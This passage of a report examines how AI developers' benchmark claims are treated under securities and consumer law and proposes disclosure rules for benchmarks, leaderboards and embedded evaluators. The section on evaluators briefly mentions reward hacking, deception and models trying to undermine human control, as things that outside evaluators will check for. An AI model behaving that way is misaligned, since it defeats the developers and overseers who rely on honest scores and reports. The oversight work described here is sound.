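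Directors and the banks that run the sale can also be liable, but they have a defense if they reasonably investigated the claims, so the banks have a reason to check any capability claim in the prospectus. Nobody outside the company has a similar legal reason to check a launch post. The risk of liability also helps explain why prospectuses warn at such length, with more than 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

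Companies also have less freedom to leave bad news out of a prospectus than out of a launch post, where they can omit a disappointing benchmark score indefinitely. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results because its filing of 26 October omitted them. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that 26 days were too few to prepare full accounts to the standard a prospectus requires. Anthropic added the results a week later, before it sold any shares in the IPO, and they showed that its growth had slowed.

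Courts judge a registration statement as of the moment it takes effect. Anthropic's took effect on 18 November, nine days after the launch. If the company had discovered a serious fault in Fable 5.2 during those nine days, it might have had to amend the prospectus.

Section 12(a)(2) covers misleading statements in a prospectus and in spoken presentations to investors, such as those at a roadshow. The seller has a defense if it did not know about the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court limited this section to public offerings, so investors in private rounds cannot sue under it. The section also does not cover a launch post that meets Rule 169, because such a post does not legally count as a prospectus. Rule 10b-5 still applies to the post if it misleads investors.

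These protections depend partly on how a company goes public. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Section 11 only if they can trace their shares to the registration statement. Tracing is difficult after a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without a conventional IPO, because registered and unregistered shares trade together. Gunderson Dettmer reported that Atkins has asked whether companies that list directly should have to file a registration statement.

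#### Forecasts

Under a 1995 law, investors generally cannot sue a listed company over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. The law does not protect forecasts made in connection with an IPO or by companies that have not yet started reporting to the SEC. A prediction by Anthropic about Claude in a quarterly report next year would therefore have more protection than the same prediction at its roadshow in November.

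Developers still have some defenses despite that exclusion. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, protects forecasts in a registration statement if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Courts also consider specific warnings that accompany a forecast. A sincere prediction that turns out wrong is not fraud. An investor who sued over the prediction in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck would have to show that the company did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it.

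### Enforcement so far

US agencies have already acted against false claims about AI, mostly by small companies.

| Company and year | Agency | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | SEC | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have that capability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | SEC | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
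| Presto Automation, 2025 | SEC | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with most orders | None |
| Workado, 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests | None |

All four companies settled. Delphia and Global Predictions gave investment advice, and the SEC's case against them concerned what they told clients and prospective clients, not sales of their own shares. Presto was a listed company, so its case is closer to that of an AI developer that misleads shareholders. The SEC did not fine Presto, citing its cooperation and weak finances. Saniger, the founder of Nate, faces much more serious consequences because his case includes criminal charges.

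The Workado case is the closest to a benchmark dispute because it concerned a single accuracy figure. The FTC, which protects consumers, alleged that the company had developed its detector for academic writing but advertised it for all kinds of text, on which it did little better than chance. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it could not support with reliable evidence. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that presents a high score on school mathematics as proof of general reasoning, if customers relied on that claim.

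Shareholders sue more often than the agencies do. Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School's Securities Class Action Clearinghouse counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These include complaints about AI's risks to a business as well as about exaggerated technology. In June 2025, shareholders sued Apple over a forecast and a demonstration, rather than a benchmark score, claiming the company had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to its assistant Siri.

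### Rules outside federal securities law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The rule covers inventing a danger to make a model look powerful as well as hiding one. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

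SB 53 does not cover an inflated programming score. Only California's attorney general can seek the law's penalty, which applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and is at most $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The attorney general's power to investigate and bad publicity would probably deter a developer of that size more than the fine.

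Z.ai, one of the Chinese developers whose launch posts Baack and colleagues studied, listed in Hong Kong under its company name, Zhipu, in January 2026. Under Hong Kong law, directors and others who authorized a prospectus must compensate investors for losses caused by false statements in it, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true. But Hong Kong has no US-style class actions, so small shareholders find it harder to share the cost of a suit.

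### Why benchmark disputes have not reached court

None of these cases depended on how a developer ran a benchmark on a leading model, and no US court appears to have decided one that did. It therefore seems unsettled whether a developer must disclose its harness, how many variants it tested or which scores it left out. Lawyers have to reason by analogy from cases about other subjects, including medicines, pizza and drive-through orders.

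Lawsuits over most of the disputed scores would also be weak. Meta and OpenAI disclosed at least part of what critics objected to, in a phrase or a footnote. Private investors seldom want a public fight that lowers the value of their shares. Most importantly, investors must have suffered a loss to recover damages, and people who bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the autumn of 2026 have mostly made large gains on paper. The first serious court test of a benchmark claim is therefore likely to come only after a developer's share price has fallen a long way.

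## Disclosure rules that would weaken the incentive

Courts may take years to decide whether a developer must reveal its harness or its unpublished scores. Benchmark makers, leaderboard operators and developers can adopt disclosure rules much sooner, and some already have. None of the rules below requires anyone to prove why a developer chose a flattering score.

| How an accurate score can mislead | Rule that would counter it | Who follows it so far |
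|---|---|---|
| The developer paid for the test or had its questions | Declare funding, ownership and access to questions | Epoch AI promised to in 2025 |
| The developer left out poor scores | Name the planned tests before running them | Apparently no leading developer |
| The developer published the best of many variants | Report or cap the number of variants, and bar withdrawals | Nobody, though Arena marks some scores "preliminary" |
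| The tested version is not the one on sale | Rank only the released version | Arena |
| The developer's own harness raised the score | Publish a standard-harness result beside it | ARC Prize |
| The developer changed scores after publication | Keep a dated log of changes | OpenAI in its system cards, Arena on its leaderboard |

### Declaring who paid for a test and who has seen it

A benchmark's makers can state in a few lines who paid for it, who owns the questions, which developers have the questions or answers, and which models they used to filter out easy questions. After the dispute over OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information without waiting to be asked. It also disclosed that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot of the benchmark.

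The statement takes almost no effort to write, but some sponsors may refuse to fund a test if they have to be named. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to reveal the company's role, and that permission came too late for the mathematicians who wrote the problems. A test maker that wants to keep a promise like Epoch's therefore has to write it into the contract before accepting the money.

A vague disclosure requirement is easy to evade. Humanity's Last Exam declared no competing interests, although one of the two organizations behind it sold data to the developers it ranked. Asking benchmark makers "Has any AI developer paid you in the past three years?" would leave less to their judgment, but a developer could still pay them through one of its investors. A declaration also doesn't show what a developer did with questions it received, so benchmark makers also need holdout sets.

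### Naming the tests in advance

Before testing a finished model, a developer could publish a list of the benchmarks it will run, with the harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts for each. At launch it would report its result on every listed benchmark or explain any omission. Readers would then know which results existed, and in Dye's model a company gains nothing by hiding a result that investors know it has.

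A developer that wants to keep its plans from rivals could publish only a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code computed from the list's text. Nobody can work out the list from the code, but changing one word of the list changes the code. When the developer publishes the list at launch, anyone can recompute the code to check that the list is the original.

#### Trial registration in medicine

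Medical researchers already enter a trial in a public registry before recruiting patients and name its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials on heart disease and its risk factors, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not yet have to register, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered, 2 (8%) did. The difference is 49 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

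Registration could have this effect by preventing researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so many of those researchers could have presented a success as their main result if they had been free to choose it afterward.

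The comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the drop, because other things changed over the same decades. By 2000, patients in the comparison groups were getting better standard care, including statins, which left less for a new treatment to improve. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry co-sponsorship was unrelated to whether a trial reported a benefit. A firmer test would compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments in the same years.

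Registration also works only if someone checks the published results against it. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with those the researchers had named beforehand. In 58 of them, the published article left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

#### Why the rule would be weaker for AI

A developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon, look at the scores and then publish a list of benchmarks it claims to have chosen beforehand. Even an honest developer knows roughly how its finished model will score, because it tests the model throughout training. Medical researchers cannot secretly run a heart trial before registering it, because the trial takes years and thousands of patients.

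A heart trial also has a natural primary outcome, such as deaths, whereas no single result settles whether a general-purpose model is good. A developer could register 200 tests, report all of them in an appendix and put the best three at the top of the launch post. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require developers to name their headline tests in advance.

A simpler rule would require developers to include every benchmark from their last launch post in the next one, with either a score or a reason for dropping it. Readers could check compliance without inside information. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it stopped reporting GDPval. Developers could give "too easy" as a stock reason, and the rule would not cover benchmarks they had never reported. But it would take very little work to follow, and a false reason would be easier to challenge than an unexplained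 omission.

### Counting and capping variants

If readers know that a developer tested 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, they can subtract about 13 Arena points from the best score to correct for luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends going beyond disclosing the count. Arena would permanently publish every variant's score, even if the developer wanted to withdraw it, and would limit each developer to a set number of variants at a time, such as three. With three equally good variants, luck would raise the best score by only about 5 points.

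A developer could get around a limit on simultaneous tests by testing three new variants a week for nine weeks, again reaching 27. A limit per release would prevent this. Permanent publication is harder to evade, but it would show rivals how a developer's unreleased models were performing, and some developers might move their testing to private panels. Arena could reveal less to rivals by publishing all the scores only at launch, under neutral labels such as "variant 1" to "variant 27".

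Arena has not adopted a cap. In its 2025 reply to the study, Arena said developers could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test. It also has a commercial reason to avoid strict limits, because it sells evaluations to the AI developers a cap would restrict. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the company raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and its annualized revenue had reached $100 million in June.

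Arena first planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had privately tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer could have avoided the label by testing ten, even though luck would still add about 12 points to the best score among ten models with 2,000 votes each. Arena's current policy has no threshold and covers any model first tested anonymously.

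A label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. Arena could remove the effect of luck by counting only votes cast after release, since the developer picked its variant before seeing them. The site can do this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward. Developers would have to wait days or weeks for a reliable score, just when they most want one.

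*The Leaderboard Illusion* also recommends a public list of the models Arena retires. It found that 205 of 243 public models had disappeared from the site's battles, while the site's code listed 47 as retired. Retirements matter because the rating formula compares models through the opponents they share. Arena promised to mark retired models, and its changelog now directs readers to a public record of removals.

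### Ranking the model customers get

After Meta promoted Llama 4 with a score from a version nobody could download, Arena said in a statement posted by Willison that it would update its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". The Decoder later reported that Arena said it ranks only the publicly released model. But Arena also said this had always been its policy, so it evidently didn't enforce that policy with Meta.

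The rule is easy to enforce for a model that anyone can download, because Arena can run the files itself. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer could send Arena's questions to a better version than customers get. To check, Arena could open an ordinary customer account, put the same questions to both versions and have judges compare the answers blind.

A developer can also nominally comply by selling the version that won the votes as an option few customers choose, or by replacing the model after the ranking appears. The choice of host can also affect a model's score. In August 2026, Arena updated its scores for two image models after switching from an outside host to the models' native service.

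### Publishing two harness results

ARC Prize now reports two results for each model, one from ARC Prize's standard harness and one from a harness that uses the developer's own settings for managing context, "with each evaluation condition clearly labeled". ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. ARC Prize described those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

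A large developer can afford the extra run, since none of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $50,000. A university that maintains a benchmark may not be able to pay that for every new model, and if developers pay instead, the university has another financial tie to declare.

A developer can still quote only the higher number, as OpenAI did in its launch post. ARC Prize could require developers to publish both numbers as a condition of early testing. ARC Prize also has to keep its own promise, since its results page in mid-November listed near-perfect scores for two rival models without naming the harness. Arena gives part of this information by including the reasoning effort and the software in the names of its entries, such as "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)".

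### Logging changed scores

After OpenAI revised the Astra launch post, Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about a test whenever they revise its score. OpenAI already keeps a dated change log in its system cards, but Forlini had to reconstruct the launch post's changes from archived copies. A useful log entry would give the old and new scores, the date and the reason, and would take minutes to write.

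Arena's changelog contains good and bad examples of disclosure. On 30 September 2026, Arena explained that its "steerability" score had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. It described the new method and promised to publish recalculated scores. Its July entry on Claude Fable 5, by contrast, gives neither the old scores nor a reason.

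A log that begins at publication also misses earlier changes, such as the higher ARC-AGI-3 score that replaced the one in OpenAI's embargoed draft.

### Audit trails for benchmarks

All these rules depend on the test itself being sound. Ganhotra proposes a broader norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*. With each score, readers would see how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, which unstated details the automatic checks require, what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the score on that part would appear too.

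SWE-bench Verified shows why a second score, one that leaves out faulty tasks, matters. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the test's 500 tasks but did not publish its verdict on each task. When OpenAI dropped the test in February 2026, the best published result was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks solved. That model's score on the other 418 tasks could be anywhere from about 77%, if it solved all 82 faulty tasks, to about 97%, if it solved none of them. Without a list of the faulty tasks, outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer.

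Auditing a test costs far less than building a leading model. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 suspect tasks, or at least 828 reviews. If each review took an hour and cost $100, 828 reviews would cost about $83,000, and developers could share the results. An audit is less reliable if the test's maker conducts it, because the maker can choose lenient reviewers or publish only its conclusions.

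Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks, which are the hardest for outsiders to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, without describing the test's contents or giving any rival's score. A developer that refuses to publish such tasks because rivals would train on them could still let an outside auditor read them.

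A benchmark can measure something narrower than its name suggests, even if an audit confirms that every task works. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks and justify the link between the tasks and the ability. A developer that lists a programming test under "reasoning" would have difficulty justifying that link.

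#### What benchmarks can reliably show

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of even good benchmarks is a ranking of models, not a measurement of how good each one is. A score of 80% on software repairs may be good evidence that a model is better than one with a lower score, but it does not mean that the model will fix 80% of the faults at a customer's company. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

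Rankings can fail too. Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains on its page about the book that models now train on huge collections of web text, so outsiders don't know how much test-like material each model has trained on. A weaker model can then outrank a stronger one because it trained on more of that material. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposed giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Researchers can do that with models they can download, but for closed models they need the developer's cooperation.

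If Hardt is right, disclosure rules should focus on comparisons. A launch post that reports an impressive score, but no rival's score under the same conditions, gives readers very little they can rely on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's records could check most of these disclosures. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

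OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the nonprofit's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for six staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks from early December |
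| Payment | METR says it takes none for evaluations | None, but OpenAI pays for computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No veto; METR could disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

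OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce will publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's safety and security committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people work for four months and have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work.

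In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators, because nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but judged that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

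Wider access does not guarantee that the public sees more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to price its IPO. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That explanation is plausible, but readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

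#### Whether they check marketing claims

None of these agreements appears to require evaluators to check a launch post. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Apollo Research will look for models that try to undermine human control.

Some of Transluce's and METR's work bears on claims that developers also use in marketing. OpenAI called Astra the world's most "aligned" model as well as its most intelligent, and Transluce may be able to say whether OpenAI's alignment tests can support the claim about alignment. METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a subject Anthropic had also described to investors in its prospectus. But METR studied the speedup as a risk, and nobody asked it to check the prospectus.

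Developers could add a small task to these arrangements. Before a launch, an embedded evaluator would compare the results table with the company's internal records and publish how many benchmarks the company ran, how many variants it tried, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. The contract would have to exempt those facts from redaction, or the company could remove them as confidential. Evaluators might object that the task would take scarce staff away from safety work, or that developers would advertise the evaluators' approval.

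Transluce and Apollo Research have shown that advance plans are practical. Transluce published what it would examine and under what terms about three weeks before its access was due to begin. Apollo Research named four areas of study in its plan. Readers can compare both plans with the final reports.

### Who could enforce the rules

A developer may put itself at a disadvantage if it adopts these rules and its rivals don't. If it publishes all its scores while an equally good rival publishes only its best five, careless readers will prefer the rival. Someone therefore has to require both developers to follow the rules.

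The owners of private benchmarks can act soonest, because a developer cannot get a score without them. ARC Prize could refuse to test unreleased models for a developer that quotes the result from only one harness. A commercial operator such as Arena could also refuse, but it would be turning away its own customers.

Since 2003, SEC rules have required listed companies that publish an adjusted profit figure to also give the closest standard figure and show how they got from one to the other. A similar rule could make a listed developer publish the standard-harness score beside its own. It would cover Anthropic, Meta and Google, but not OpenAI until its shares are listed. The SEC would need an agreed standard for each benchmark, but AI testing has no equivalent of the accounting rules. The FTC can already act against unsupported claims to customers, whether or not a company is listed, though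 usually after the advertising has run.

A stock exchange could make disclosure a condition of listing. But exchanges earn fees from listed companies and compete for large ones, so if Nasdaq alone imposed a strict rule, OpenAI could list on the New York Stock Exchange instead.

In a private round, a lead investor can demand a full list of test results and make the company promise in the contract that the list is complete. Other readers benefit only if the investor also insists on publication. The investor has the most bargaining power just before signing. Afterward, flattering scores raise the value of the investor's shares, so it has less reason to enforce the promise.

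Medical journals did much to make researchers register clinical trials. Since 2005, leading journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, and researchers need those publications for their careers. AI developers can announce a model on their own websites, so journals have little influence over launch posts. But journals have some influence over papers that introduce benchmarks, and could require authors to state who has seen the questions.

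Journalists could agree not to print a self-reported score without the harness and reasoning effort used to produce it. Many receive launch material under embargo, which gives them time to ask for these details. An outlet that holds out alone risks publishing after its competitors, so the agreement would need several large outlets. Even without an agreement, a single reporter can compare archived copies of a launch post, and Forlini published the changes to OpenAI's scores about a day after Astra's launch.
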